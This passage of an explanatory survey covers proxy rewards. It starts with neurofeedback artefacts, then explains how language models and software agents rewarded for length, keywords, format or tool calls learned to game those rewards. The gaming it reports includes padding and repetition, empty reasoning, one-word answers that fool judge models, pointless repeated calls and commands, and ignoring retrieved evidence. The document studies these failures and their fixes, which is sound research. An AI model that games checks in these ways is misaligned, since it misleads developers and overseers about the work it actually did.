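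*Beware* reports a clear case of neurofeedback training muscle activity instead of brain activity. Healthy adults practised raising or lowering beta activity between 15 and 22 cycles a second, or received sham feedback that did not depend on it. Trainers and trainees both reported good results, yet the trained brain activity did not change. Muscle activity increased during the sessions. All but one of the people who showed this increase were in the group rewarded for raising beta, and none were in the group rewarded for lowering it. Only one of the 12 people with sham feedback showed excessive muscle activity, and it did not change systematically over the training.

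The muscle activity appeared almost entirely where it earned a reward, which suggests that participants had learned to produce it. We would expect restlessness or tiredness to cause it in all three groups. Participants may have learned this without knowing it, since anyone who happened to tense a muscle would have seen the display respond and could have repeated whatever seemed to work. The researchers could not rule out some change in brain activity hidden by the muscle signal.

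Filtering the recordings afterwards removes muscle artefacts from the analysis but not from the feedback. In *Train Your Brain?*, the researchers filtered the data before analysing their results, but participants had trained on the raw signal, so someone could still have spent the sessions learning to tense their face. The researchers concluded that any benefits could not be credited to training a particular frequency.

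Filtering during the session is harder, because many of the best methods need too much computation to keep up with a live display. *Neurofeedback for Management of Musculoskeletal Pain* (2026) relied instead on instructions, observation and electrode checks. It trained the alpha band, which has a different frequency pattern from most muscle activity, so muscle tension alone is unlikely to explain its results. But the researchers could not rule out some contamination, and the study had no sham group.

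Sham feedback looks like real feedback but does not respond to the brain activity being trained. It shows how much of a change comes from expectation, effort or sitting through the session. Brain signals can change without any training. *Spontaneous Modulation of Standard EEG Frequency Bands During a Neurofeedback‐Like Task* (2025) found that alpha activity rose over time on its own. *Spontaneous Modulation of Alpha Power During a Neurofeedback Session Without Instructions* (2026) cites several studies in which alpha increased even when participants had no chance to train it. Without a sham group, a trainer could easily mistake this rise for learning.

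Sham feedback does not rule out muscle artefacts. If clenching the jaw makes the feedback bar grow, participants can learn to clench, which they could not learn from watching a recording of another person's feedback. Real feedback could then change the raw EEG signal more than sham feedback does, even if nobody's brain activity had changed. A convincing trial needs a sham group and a check for artefacts, and preferably an outcome measured without EEG.

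Some sham-controlled studies measure such a result. *Neurofeedback-Linked Suppression of Cortical β Bursts Speeds Up Movement Initiation* (2020) compared real feedback with recordings of other people's resting brain activity, and neither the participants nor the experimenters knew who received which. People trained to suppress short bursts of beta activity began movements faster, which EEG contamination alone can't easily explain.

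In *Neurofeedback and attention modulate somatosensory alpha oscillations but not pain perception* (2025), participants focused on one hand while they trained the balance of alpha activity between the two sides of the brain, and followed the same instructions in sham sessions. Their alpha activity changed but their perception of pain did not. Participants may have made a real change in their brain activity that had little influence on pain, so the result need not mean that anyone produced a false signal.

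Such careful controls are still uncommon in at least one part of the field. *EEG-Based Neurofeedback in Athletes and Non-Athletes* (2025), a review, found that 29 percent of studies gave a comparison group plausible feedback that did not depend on the participants' performance. Only 6 percent met the review's stricter standard, which required feedback entirely disconnected from the participant's body. Many of the studies only compared people before and after training.

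## Language models rewarded for long or careful-looking reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can record every word, but they cannot easily tell whether the words helped to solve the problem. Some have therefore rewarded features that usually accompany good reasoning, such as length, words that suggest checking, and a correct layout. Developers have also rewarded tool calls for a similar reason.

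### Longer reasoning and better answers

In *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the training behind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model known for its long written reasoning. In one experiment, they rewarded a model for correct, properly formatted answers to mathematics problems, but not for length. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems for strong American high-school students, rose from about 2 percent to 37 percent. Over the same period, its answers grew steadily from about 500 tokens.

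Length and accuracy may rise together because a longer answer has room for a second approach, a check and a correction. But among the answers of any one model, the longer ones are more often wrong. A 7-billion-parameter model that Chen and colleagues tested averaged 7,634 tokens when it got an AIME problem right and 19,420 when it got one wrong. Difficulty probably explains much of this, since hard problems take more writing and produce more mistakes. In another experiment, training raised a small model's AIME accuracy from 29 to 39 percent while its answers became slightly shorter. Chen and colleagues concluded that length is a consequence of better reasoning, not a cause.

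The same figures gave them a reason to reward length. If correct answers are usually shorter, rewarding correctness might teach a model to be brief and so discourage it from exploring. They tried several ways to counter this effect.

### What a length bonus pays for

The most direct was a bonus for every extra token. An answer of length $L$, where the longest permitted answer is $L_{\max}$, scored

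$$R = \frac{L}{L_{\max}} + c,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct and −1 if it is wrong. Correct answers score between 1 and 2, and wrong ones between −1 and 0, so even the longest wrong answer scores less than the shortest correct one.

This is less safe than it looks, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model produces. If a problem is too hard for the model, all its answers are wrong, and the only way to score better is to write more. A wrong answer that uses 10 percent of the length limit scores −0.9, while one that fills the limit scores 0.

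A common training algorithm, GRPO, magnifies this effect. The model answers each problem several times. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose four answers use 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of the length limit. If all four are wrong, their adjusted scores are about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3, so training favours the longest. If the two shorter ones are correct, the adjusted scores are about 0.9, 1.1, −1.1 and −0.9, and length hardly matters. On problems that the model always solves, the adjusted scores again depend only on length.

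A correct answer always scores higher than padding, but an attempt that might fail can score lower on average. An attempt that uses 10 percent of the limit and succeeds with probability $p$ scores $0.1 + 2p - 1$ on average. Padding to the limit scores 0, so the attempt is better only if $p$ is above 45 percent. A model could get the highest score, nearly 2, by solving the problem, padding and then giving its answer just before the limit. If it pads too much, the limit cuts off the response before the answer appears, and the score drops to 0.

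In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the bonus lengthened answers more than any other method they tried, but accuracy fell. They read samples and found that fewer answers finished within the limit, which left more questions unanswered. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) later tested the same reward in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*. By the 54th training step, the limit was cutting off 52.9 percent of answers, and accuracy had fallen badly.

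Two of Chen and colleagues' other methods encouraged longer answers through the choice of training examples, without a bonus. One trained the model only on questions whose correct answers were longer on average than the wrong ones. The other trained it on long correct answers alongside short wrong ones. Accuracy declined with both, so developers can create the same pressure this way.

Restricting the bonus to correct answers does not solve the problem either. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried a reward that rose with length for correct answers and was zero for wrong ones. Response length grew very rapidly, and the model did somewhat worse on later tests because it often failed to stop in time.

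Answers can also outgrow the limit when nobody rewards length. Yeo and colleagues saw this in two models that they rewarded only for correct answers, and accuracy fell there too. A developer therefore needs a comparison run before concluding that a length bonus made answers longer. In Chen and colleagues' runs without the bonus, a model that already wrote long answers kept improving while the length of its answers fluctuated or fell, so the bonus probably did cause the growth they saw.

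### Counting "wait" and "verify"

With one of Chen and colleagues' rewards, answers still became longer, but without the same decline in accuracy. This reward counted the words "however", "but", "wait", "verify" and "alternatively" up to a maximum of 20, divided the count by 20, and added the same 1 or −1 for correctness.

The cap is a likely reason. The model gets the whole bonus for using twenty short words, and using more of them adds nothing to it. Those twenty words take up very little of an answer that runs to thousands of tokens, so the model still has room to finish.

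This does not show that the model checked its work more carefully, because twenty uses of "wait" with no checking would earn the full reward. Chen and colleagues do not report how often a keyword introduced a real check. Their result suggests that a small, capped reward for careful-looking words does little harm, but not that it improves reasoning.

Yeo and colleagues give good reasons to distrust such counts. In some runs they changed the discount factor, which sets how far back from the end of an answer the credit for a correct result extends. At a factor of 0.99, a token 500 places before the end receives less than 1 percent of the credit. The model then wrote "alternatively" more often, which made it seem to consider more options, but it was abandoning approaches that did not quickly lead to an answer. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell from 50.4 percent before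 this stage of training to 47.9 percent. When the whole answer received full credit, the model scored 57.8 percent.

Accuracy can also rise without an increase in words that suggest careful reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised another model's MATH-500 score from 52.0 to 77.4 percent with no clear increase in its use of "wait", "alternatively" or "recheck".

### Repetition on hard questions

Yeo and colleagues also designed a length reward that avoids the most obvious faults of a simple bonus for length. A correct answer scores more if it is short, which encourages the model to stop once it has finished, and a wrong answer loses less if it is long, which encourages the model to keep working. In one set of runs, correct answers scored from 2 for the shortest to 1 for the longest, and wrong answers from −10 for the shortest to 0 for the longest. Any answer that reached the length limit scored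 −10.

This reward made length and training accuracy much steadier, but a wrong answer could still gain up to 10 points by being long if it stopped in time. With enough training, the model began repeating itself to lengthen its answers to hard questions instead of learning to solve them. Meanwhile, it wrote "alternatively" less often.

Repetition is easy to detect mechanically. Yeo and colleagues' program checks an answer for any run of $N$ tokens that has already appeared and penalises each token in the repeated run. With a run length of 40 and a penalty of 0.05 per token, repeating a 40-token passage lowers the score by 2 points. In the same setup, where answers could be up to 14,336 tokens long, 40 extra tokens improved a wrong answer's score by at most 0.044. Before any discounting, the penalty for exact repetition was therefore about 45 times the largest possible gain from the added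 length.

Yeo and colleagues trained one model with the repetition penalty and one without. The model trained with it did better on their tests and wrote shorter answers. When the penalty fell mainly on text close to the repetition, the model scored 58.0 percent on MATH-500 and 4.6 percent on AIME, compared with 55.7 and 5.0 percent when the penalty applied equally to all the preceding text. Differences this small between single training runs could easily be due to chance.

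No single strength of repetition penalty suits every stage of training. When the model got few problems right, the length reward pushed it harder towards long answers, so it repeated itself more and needed a stronger penalty. A model could avoid the penalty by changing a word in each repeated passage.

In *Gazal-R1*, Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025) trained a medical model on multiple-choice questions. They first penalised answers for being too long. The average length fell from about 1,428 tokens to 245 and then rose to 465, but some answers were poorly written and seemed to contain invented material. They then switched to Yeo and colleagues' length reward. The model repeated phrases to raise its score, so they added their own repetition penalty.

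Adly and colleagues' version looks for repeated sequences of three words instead of 40 tokens. A shorter sequence catches more padding, but it also catches ordinary phrases such as "the patient has", so the penalty applies only when repeats make up more than a set share of the answer. Around step 526, the model also padded its answers by putting double asterisks around nearly every word and adding meaningless filler, although it later recovered. Because the training combined several rewards, their final scores do not show how much the repetition penalty contributed.

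### A length reward that peaks halfway

Xin and colleagues obtained much better results from a reward that never checks whether an answer is correct. An answer earns 1 point for its format if it puts a valid mathematical expression in the box reserved for the final answer. It can earn up to 1 more for its length. With $x = L/L_{\max}$ and a turning point $p$, normally 0.5, the length reward is

$$R_l = \begin{cases} 1 - \left(1 - \dfrac{x}{p}\right)^2 & \text{if } x \le p, \\[2ex] 1 - 2\left(\dfrac{x-p}{1-p}\right)^2 & \text{if } x > p. \end{cases}$$

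The score rises from 0 for an empty answer to 1 at half the length limit, then falls to −1 at the limit. An answer without a valid box cannot score above 0.

Xin and colleagues trained six models on about 17,000 problems and compared this reward with rewards for correct answers and for format alone. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and a third competition set.

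| Model | Before training | Correct answers | Format only | Format and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 62.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, further trained | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 13.7 |
| Mathstral 7B | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 31.8 |

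A reward that ignores correctness can raise accuracy if the model can already solve the problems. Before training with these rewards, Qwen2.5-Math 7B solved 94.0 percent of MATH-500 problems at least once in 64 attempts, and no reward raised that above 94.4 percent. Training made a correct answer more likely on the first attempt. About 85 percent of the improvement came in the first 15 steps, when models mainly learned the format.

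Part of the improvement came from formatting answers so that they could be marked. In a separate comparison on MATH-500, the format reward raised the share of answers that were properly formatted from 87.3 to 96.3 percent and the share that were correct from 61.7 to 70.1 percent. Format is a much better proxy for correctness than length here, because an answer without a valid box cannot count as correct.

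Some researchers suspect that Qwen2.5 models saw older test problems during their original training, which would inflate these scores. Xin and colleagues therefore added three tests that they considered unaffected. The 7B model's average on these tests rose from 5.2 to 18.8 percent when it was rewarded for format and length, and to 16.3 percent when it was rewarded for correct answers.

Whether rewarding length helped is less clear. More than half of the 7B model's lead over the version trained on correct answers comes from two extra AIME problems. When Xin and colleagues replaced the length reward's curve with straight lines that had the same peak and end points, the average was 51.0 percent, slightly below the result for rewarding format alone. The length reward added almost nothing for the 72B model, but 4 or 5 points for the Llama and Mathstral models.

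This reward seems to have avoided the damage that the simple bonus caused mainly because it starts to fall well before answers reach the length limit. When Xin and colleagues moved the peak to the limit, so that longer answers never lost points for their length, answers quickly grew towards the limit and many were incomplete. When they put the peak at 10 percent of the limit, answers kept shrinking and accuracy fell after an early rise. Peaks between 40 and 80 percent gave similar averages, from 55.4 to 57.4 percent. The simple bonus had failed even though it included information about correctness.

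This does not explain why the model did not pad its answers to half the limit. Repetition in its answers dropped sharply within 15 steps and stayed low, although Xin and colleagues print one answer that keeps repeating the same failed steps. Their main runs lasted only about 100 steps, and Yeo and colleagues saw heavy repetition only after enough training, so it might have appeared in a longer run. Xin and colleagues expect little benefit for models that lack the underlying ability, and they tested the method mainly on mathematics.

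### Format rewards without the reasoning

A format reward can also teach a model to stop reasoning. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict which of two research ideas would do better on a given benchmark. The model gained 3 points for a correct prediction and lost 3 for a wrong one. It also gained or lost half a point depending on whether it marked off a section for reasoning, and another half point depending on whether it labelled its answer. The reward did not depend on what the reasoning section contained.

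Partway through training, the model stopped writing any reasoning but still received the format rewards. An empty reasoning section is what the first section calls a simulated signal. Mule and colleagues then penalised responses shorter than 600 characters and strengthened a constraint that keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour. The model responded with empty compliance, repeating three or four sentences before each prediction.

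The model could predict well without reasoning, so training gave it little incentive to keep reasoning. Mule and colleagues counted a prediction as correct only if the model chose the better idea in both orders of presentation, so guessing would score 25 percent. The model trained with this reward scored 72.7 percent, compared with 71.4 percent for one that wrote coherent reasoning and 77.1 percent for one trained to give only the answer. Although a developer who needs only the prediction has lost nothing, a researcher cannot learn from a few repeated sentences why one idea looks better.

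Mule and colleagues obtained coherent reasoning by first training the model on a small set of explanations taken from research papers, then applying the same reward. But when the training algorithm was a variant of GRPO, the reasoning became short again, and the model often gave superficial reasons, such as one idea being more recent, even when neither description contained a date. Even when the reasoning was coherent, it may not have led the model to its prediction, since the reward still did not depend on the reasoning's content.

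### Judges that accepted an opening phrase

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that failed because of its judge model. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received each question, a reference answer and the model's response, and output yes or no for whether the response matched the reference. During training, the model's responses collapsed to fewer than 30 tokens. The judge kept accepting them even though they consisted of phrases that usually introduce a solution, such as "Solution", with no solution after them.

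Zhao and colleagues tested how widespread the problem was by giving a range of judges ten responses that contained no answer. Some were introductory phrases, and others were only a blank space or a punctuation mark. The table shows how often each judge wrongly accepted them on questions from many subjects.

| Judge | Average over ten responses | Most often accepted response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
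| Llama 3 8B | 55.0% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| Omni-Judge | 19.6% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| General-Verifier | 4.6% | 26.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Omni-Judge, General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM are specialised judges, while the others are general-purpose models. Judges that did well on one set of questions did not always do well on another. General-Verifier accepted a blank space as the answer to 66.8 percent of problems in a mathematics set, and o1 accepted one introductory phrase as the answer to 10.8 percent of questions in the NaturalReasoning set.

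These rates help to explain why training collapsed. Qwen2.5 72B accepted the single word "Solution" on 69.2 percent of the questions in the table. A model that could solve only 40 percent of them would get far more reward by writing that word than by trying to solve them. As with idle queries in the first section, reinforcement learning can make the empty response common even if the model produces it only occasionally at first. The gain is largest on problems the model cannot solve, because an honest attempt at those gets no reward.

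Larger judges were often easier to fool than smaller ones. One possible explanation is that a capable judge solves the problem itself and marks the response correct because its own answer matches the reference. This would fit another finding by Zhao and colleagues, that judges made far fewer of these mistakes when they were given the reference answer and the response but not the question.

Two common precautions, asking the judge to reason before deciding and taking the majority verdict of several attempts, did not consistently help. A majority vote corrects occasional errors, but it makes an error more frequent when the judge already makes it more than half the time. For example, if a judge accepts an empty response 69 percent of the time and its votes are independent, a majority of five accepts it about 82 percent of the time.

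Zhao and colleagues fixed the problem by training new judges on data that included unfinished solutions. They started with the 160,000 marked responses an earlier team had used to train Multi-sub RM. They then had GPT-4o mini write solutions to 20,000 of the questions, kept only the first sentence of each solution, and labelled it wrong. Here the truncated solutions were training examples, but researchers also truncate reasoning to detect cheating.

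One of the new judges started from the same base model as Multi-sub RM, so comparing the two shows roughly what the extra examples achieved. On NaturalReasoning, Multi-sub RM accepted a blank space 11.5 percent of the time, while the new judge accepted it 0.1 percent of the time. For one introductory phrase, the rate fell from 10.9 to 2.0 percent. None of the ten test responses appeared in the training examples, so the judge had learned something more general than a list of banned phrases. It also did not become too strict, as its verdicts on ordinary answers agreed closely with those of human markers (Cohen's kappa was 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance).

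The repair was incomplete, since a larger judge trained on the same examples still accepted a single comma as the answer to 5.1 percent of NaturalReasoning questions. All the judges tested date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates do not show how often a current judge would make the same mistake. Zhao and colleagues also studied only phrases that open a piece of reasoning, and left for later research those that tend to come near the end, such as a claim to have checked the answer.

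## Software agents rewarded for tool calls and procedural steps

A tool call seems like better evidence of work than a phrase such as "Solution", because it leaves a record outside the model's own text. A logged search query shows that the agent sent it, but not whether the agent needed or considered the results.

### One training episode

Suppose a research agent is asked which city the director of a film was born in. It writes some reasoning, sends a query to a search tool and receives a list of web pages with short extracts. It may search again or open a page before it answers. The training program then calculates a reward.

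Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, give the usual reward for such agents as

$$R = \lambda R_{\text{format}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{answer}}.$$

The format score checks that the agent has marked off its reasoning correctly and that its tool calls are well formed. The answer score checks the final answer. The weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two scores.

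Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.2 and both scores run from 0 to 1. An agent earns 1 if it finds the director's biography and takes the city from it, but it also earns 1 if it already knows the city, sends a query anyway and ignores the results. An agent that sends a well-formed query but guesses the wrong city earns 0.2. Neither part of the reward compares the answer with the text the agent retrieved.

The retrieved text still matters when the agent doesn't know the answer. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compares six agents on 830 questions. On 366 of these, some agents retrieved the key evidence and others did not. Those that retrieved it answered correctly 73.8 percent of the time, and the others only 2.2 percent. A reward for correct answers gives an agent a strong reason to find and use evidence on questions this hard, but much less reason on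 questions it can answer from memory.

### Paying for calls

The reward above does not increase with extra calls. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried a reward that gave an agent an incentive to make them. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on chemistry questions that need between two and six tool calls, such as looking up a compound's identifier and then using it to find the molecular weight. The reward was the share of calls on a list of correct ones for each question that the agent made with the right tool and inputs, with no penalty for extra calls.

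The trained agent made 18.33 calls per question, although the questions needed only 3.15 on average. About half of its calls went to a tool it had already used. In 97 percent of attempts, it reached its call limit without giving an answer, which did not reduce its reward because the reward depended only on the calls. Some of the repetition was probably guesswork, since trying a tool with several inputs improves the chance that one of them matches the list.

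Dariani and colleagues solved this by also counting precision, the share of the agent's calls that were on the list. They combined precision $p$ with recall $r$, the share of the listed calls that the agent made, in a standard score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p+r}.$$

If a question needs 3 calls and the agent makes 18, including those 3, recall $r$ is 1 but precision $p$ is one sixth, so the score is about 0.29. Making just the 3 correct calls scores 1. With each of three rewards that included precision, the agent averaged between 3.06 and 3.16 calls and always finished within its budget.

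This remedy requires a list of correct calls, which a developer rarely has for an open research question with several good ways to reach the answer. Accurate calls also don't guarantee good answers. When Dariani and colleagues used one of the improved rewards on a Llama model that had already learned from worked examples, its $F_1$ score for tool choice rose from 94.8 to 95.9 percent, but its share of correct answers fell from 69.5 to 64.0 percent. That drop is 11 questions out of 200 and could be due to chance. Two Qwen models improved on both measures.

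The number of tool calls is a poor signal of effort even when no reward depends on it. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, when agents disagreed on a question, the correct ones had made 14 fewer searches on average than the others. An agent that has not found the evidence probably keeps looking, much as models write longer reasoning on problems they get wrong. Rewarding more searches would therefore favour agents that were struggling to find the evidence.

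### Tool-call hacking

Ma and colleagues define tool-call hacking as earning a high reward through well-formed calls and correct answers when the agent's reasoning and actions do not causally depend on what the tools return. An agent can answer every training question correctly from memory and still be hacking. The danger is that it will sound equally well informed when its memory is wrong or out of date. The definition covers only tools that retrieve information, because the result of a calculation or a program usually has a visible effect on the answer.

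Two possible signs of tool-call hacking are that the agent settles into a narrow pattern of calls, and that its reasoning and answers stay the same when someone changes what the tools return.

To track the narrowing, they calculated the entropy of the agent's tool choices throughout training. If an agent has $K$ tools and sends a share $p_i$ of its calls to tool $i$, this is

$$\tilde{H} = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{i} p_i \log p_i.$$

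The measure is 1 if the agent uses all its tools equally and 0 if it uses only one. An agent that divides its calls among three tools in shares of 90, 5 and 5 percent scores about 0.36. The measure fell during the training of DeepResearcher, an existing agent rewarded for format and correct answers. For an agent trained with the Proof-of-Use method, it varied widely at first and then settled at an intermediate level.

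Ma and colleagues also trained a version of DeepResearcher with a larger set of tools. It sent 94.6 percent of its calls to web search, which returns titles and short extracts, and 3.2 percent to the browser, which reads whole pages.

These figures measure the agent's behaviour directly, but a narrow choice of tools is not enough to show tool-call hacking. An agent could send all its queries to one search engine and read every extract carefully. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) makes a similar point about its own results. Its agents received a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and ten Qwen3.5 answers adopted it. In eight of those attempts, the agent had retrieved the page with the correct evidence, but it had opened the page in only three. Previews can also supply evidence, so an unopened page does not prove that the agent ignored the evidence, and ten answers are too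 few to estimate how often this happens.

### Altering the evidence

A more direct test is to change what a tool returned and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. Ma and colleagues built this into training. After each tool response, their agent has to state whether the results were helpful and, if so, cite them by number. It earns 1 if the statement is well formed and consistent and cites results that exist, and loses 1 otherwise. An agent could satisfy this rule by always writing "yes" and citing the first result, so they added a reward that depends on how the agent responds to altered evidence.

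When the agent judges the results helpful, the training program replaces the text the agent cited with text on an unrelated topic. The reward is $q - q'$, where $q$ is the probability that the agent would say "yes" before the change and $q'$ is the probability afterwards. If the probability drops from 0.9 to 0.2, the reward is 0.7, and if it stays at 0.9, the reward is zero. When the agent judges the results unhelpful, the program replaces one of them with invented text that seems relevant to the question, and the reward is $q' - q$. In the main experiments, the program tested one step per attempt, chosen at random from those with a valid citation.

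The total reward averages the citation reward, this evidence reward and an answer reward. The answer reward is based on judge models' assessments of how well the cited text supports the answer and whether the answer is correct. Correctness gets more weight as the agent improves. An attempt with an invalid format scores −1.

An agent can ignore the evidence and still score fairly well under this scheme. If it cites its sources correctly and earns a full answer reward, it scores $(1 + 0 + 1)/3$, or about 0.67, even if its verdicts never respond to altered evidence. With the same citation and answer rewards, an agent whose "yes" probability falls by 0.7 when the evidence is altered scores 0.90. Training compares attempts with one another, so this difference can still steer the agent towards using the evidence, as long as attempts at the same question differ in how they respond to the alteration.

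The alteration also tests only the agent's verdict on the evidence, so an agent could learn to recognise text on the wrong topic and still answer from memory. Because the invented text need not be true, the agent is rewarded for judging a plausible fabrication helpful. This is reasonable if "helpful" only means relevant, but it could cause problems if the agent then believes the text.

The choice of substitute matters too. *IG-Search* (2026) also rewards each search by comparing the retrieved documents with a substitute. Using random documents as the substitute gave an average answer score of 0.430, while removing the documents gave 0.403. The paper attributes the lower score to the difference in length, which affects the comparison whatever the documents contain. Using the least relevant results for the same query gave 0.414, because they still overlapped with the topic. A good substitute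 therefore lacks the useful information but is about as long as the original documents.

### Better answers and less gaming

Across seven sets of questions, a judge model marked an average of 67.4 percent of answers correct for the agent trained with Proof-of-Use, compared with 60.2 percent for DeepResearcher with the same larger set of tools. The Proof-of-Use agent was first trained to imitate attempts by GPT-5, but imitation alone does not explain the result, because a version with only that training averaged 41.9 percent. These scores do not measure how often either agent ignored its evidence.

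Ma and colleagues also tested both agents on biomedical questions, with and without an extra tool that was irrelevant to the task. The table gives their answer scores.

| Question set | DeepResearcher | With irrelevant tool | Proof-of-Use | With irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 38.9 | 31.8 | 45.6 | 43.9 |
| PQArefEval | 42.1 | 37.6 | 48.7 | 48.3 |

The irrelevant tool hurt DeepResearcher's performance much more than that of the agent Ma and colleagues trained. They see this as a sign that their training mitigates tool-call hacking, but it could equally suggest that DeepResearcher was using what its tools returned, since an agent that answered entirely from memory should lose little when some of the results are useless. The drop shows that DeepResearcher chose its tools badly, which is a different fault from tool-call hacking.

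In a more direct test, Ma and colleagues replaced the text of a tool response with the single word "content". DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and moved on to the next check. The agent trained with Proof-of-Use wrote that it had found nothing relevant and would try another tool. Ma and colleagues say the pattern was consistent across questions, but they print only one example for each agent and give no rate. Running this test on all 3,197 of their main evaluation questions and counting how often the final answer stayed the same would measure tool-call hacking much better than the answer scores do.

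### Running the same test again

Programming agents often work through dozens of steps, so developers may want to reward good practice along the way. In *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a plan for each task, with stages such as reproducing a bug, fixing it and verifying the fix. The system then translates the plan into Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs, and specifies what must be true at the end of each stage. A program checks some of these conditions, and a judge model evaluates the rest.

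A plan might require the agent to keep fixing and retesting its code. Wang and colleagues warn that an agent may learn to run the same test command several times without fixing anything, misleading the judge into counting this as retrying. This would be empty compliance, because the test really runs but the code doesn't improve between runs.

The reward seems to limit what an agent can gain by fooling the judge. In a successful attempt, each step scores 1.5 if its stage passes the judge's check and 0.5 if it does not. In a failed attempt, the scores are −0.8 and −1.2, so fooling the judge can never make a failed attempt score higher than a successful one.

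But the stage reward can still dominate training on tasks that the agent always fails. Wang and colleagues use stage rewards only for tasks that the agent fails every time or solves at least 75 percent of the time. Suppose four attempts at a task all fail, each has one step in the testing stage, and the judge approves only one of those steps. The attempt with the approved step scores −0.8, and the other three score −1.2. The training algorithm, a variant of GRPO, adjusts these scores to about 1.7 and −0.6. If only results were rewarded, one real success among four attempts would receive the same 1.7. The bonus for long reasoning had the same problem.

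### Penalties without rewards

Wang and colleagues responded with a check on every step that can lower its score but never raise it. Six rules penalise an agent for:

- running the same command for a third time in a row
- running commands that do nothing or only wait
- printing fixed text to the screen
- running a script that only prints fixed text
- taking a step without any action before the end of the task
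- repeating a command within a stage without changing anything in between

A program applies these rules, so the agent cannot get around them with persuasive text. If the check also rewarded good steps, an agent could collect more reward by taking more of them. A later section explains potential-based progress rewards, which address that problem differently.

A step that breaks a rule scores −1 or less. This can lower the step's score by 2.5 points in a successful attempt, but the penalty is much smaller on tasks that the agent always fails. On those tasks, a rule-breaking step that helps to fool the judge scores −1 instead of −0.8, which is still better than the −1.2 for an honest step in a stage that fails its check. If the stage fails anyway, breaking a rule does not lower the score.

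Even so, the penalties appear to have worked. Wang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model in two 30-round runs, one with the penalties and one without. Repeated commands rose to 66.8 percent above their level before training in the run without penalties, while the run with them had almost none. The agent trained without penalties also made 18.7 percent more tool calls than the other. It learned to print fixed text and repeat read-only commands, which misled the judge but contributed little to the solution. It solved 49.4 percent of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, compared with 56.0 percent for the agent trained with penalties.

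The warning about what an agent may learn came with a measured example, although the experiment compared only two training runs. The count of repeated commands is an imperfect measure of gaming because the same rules define the penalties and identify the repetitions. The agent could have switched to something the rules miss, such as adding a blank line to a file before each new test. Its better score on real software issues makes it less likely that it only switched to another form of gaming. The rules may also penalise honest work, such as waiting for a server to start or repeating a test that fails at random.

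Wang and colleagues also checked the stage verdicts by having another AI system review 5,912 of them. It disagreed with 4.84 percent, often because the judge had seen only part of a long record. A low average error rate is only partly reassuring, because training makes any empty step more common if it reliably passes.

### Paying only for the result

Developers can avoid these problems with step rewards by rewarding only the result. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MUA-RL*, trained agents to handle customer service requests for a shop and an airline. The agent talks to a customer, played by another language model, and looks up or changes records in a database. It earns a reward of 1 if it completes the task according to its instructions and 0 otherwise, whichever tools it uses.

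Zhao and colleagues say this reduces reward hacking, because a well-formed call earns no reward by itself. They did not test this against a reward for calls, but their claim fits what happened during training, when the agents made fewer calls to a calculator and to a tool for writing down their thoughts, neither of which contributed much to completing the tasks.

An agent rewarded only for success gets very little feedback on difficult tasks. Zhao and colleagues had the agent attempt each task eight times and compared the results. If all eight attempts fail, they all score 0, and the comparison gives no reason to prefer one to another. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds 5 percent of the time will fail all eight about 66 percent of the time, and one that succeeds 1 percent of the time will do so about 92 percent of the time. When one attempt does succeed, every step in it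 gets the same credit, including any pointless tool calls.

Partly for this reason, Zhao and colleagues first trained their models on about 2,000 example conversations. Their largest model scored 28.4 percent on a separate test of tool use with this preparation and 19.3 percent without it, which was about the same as its score before any training.

Wang and colleagues also compared their method with rewarding results alone. On programming tasks, the agent rewarded only for results improved for 15 rounds, then fell back to roughly its starting level by round 20. The agent with all three kinds of reward improved throughout the 30 rounds. Wang and colleagues suggest that rewarding only results may have reinforced unhelpful steps in successful attempts, but they did not test this explanation.

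A result can also be an incomplete proxy for good service. The customer service tasks originally required the agent to tell the customer certain facts, such as how many items were in stock. Zhao and colleagues removed this requirement during training because it made correct tool use harder to learn. The agent could then earn the full reward without telling the customer these facts.

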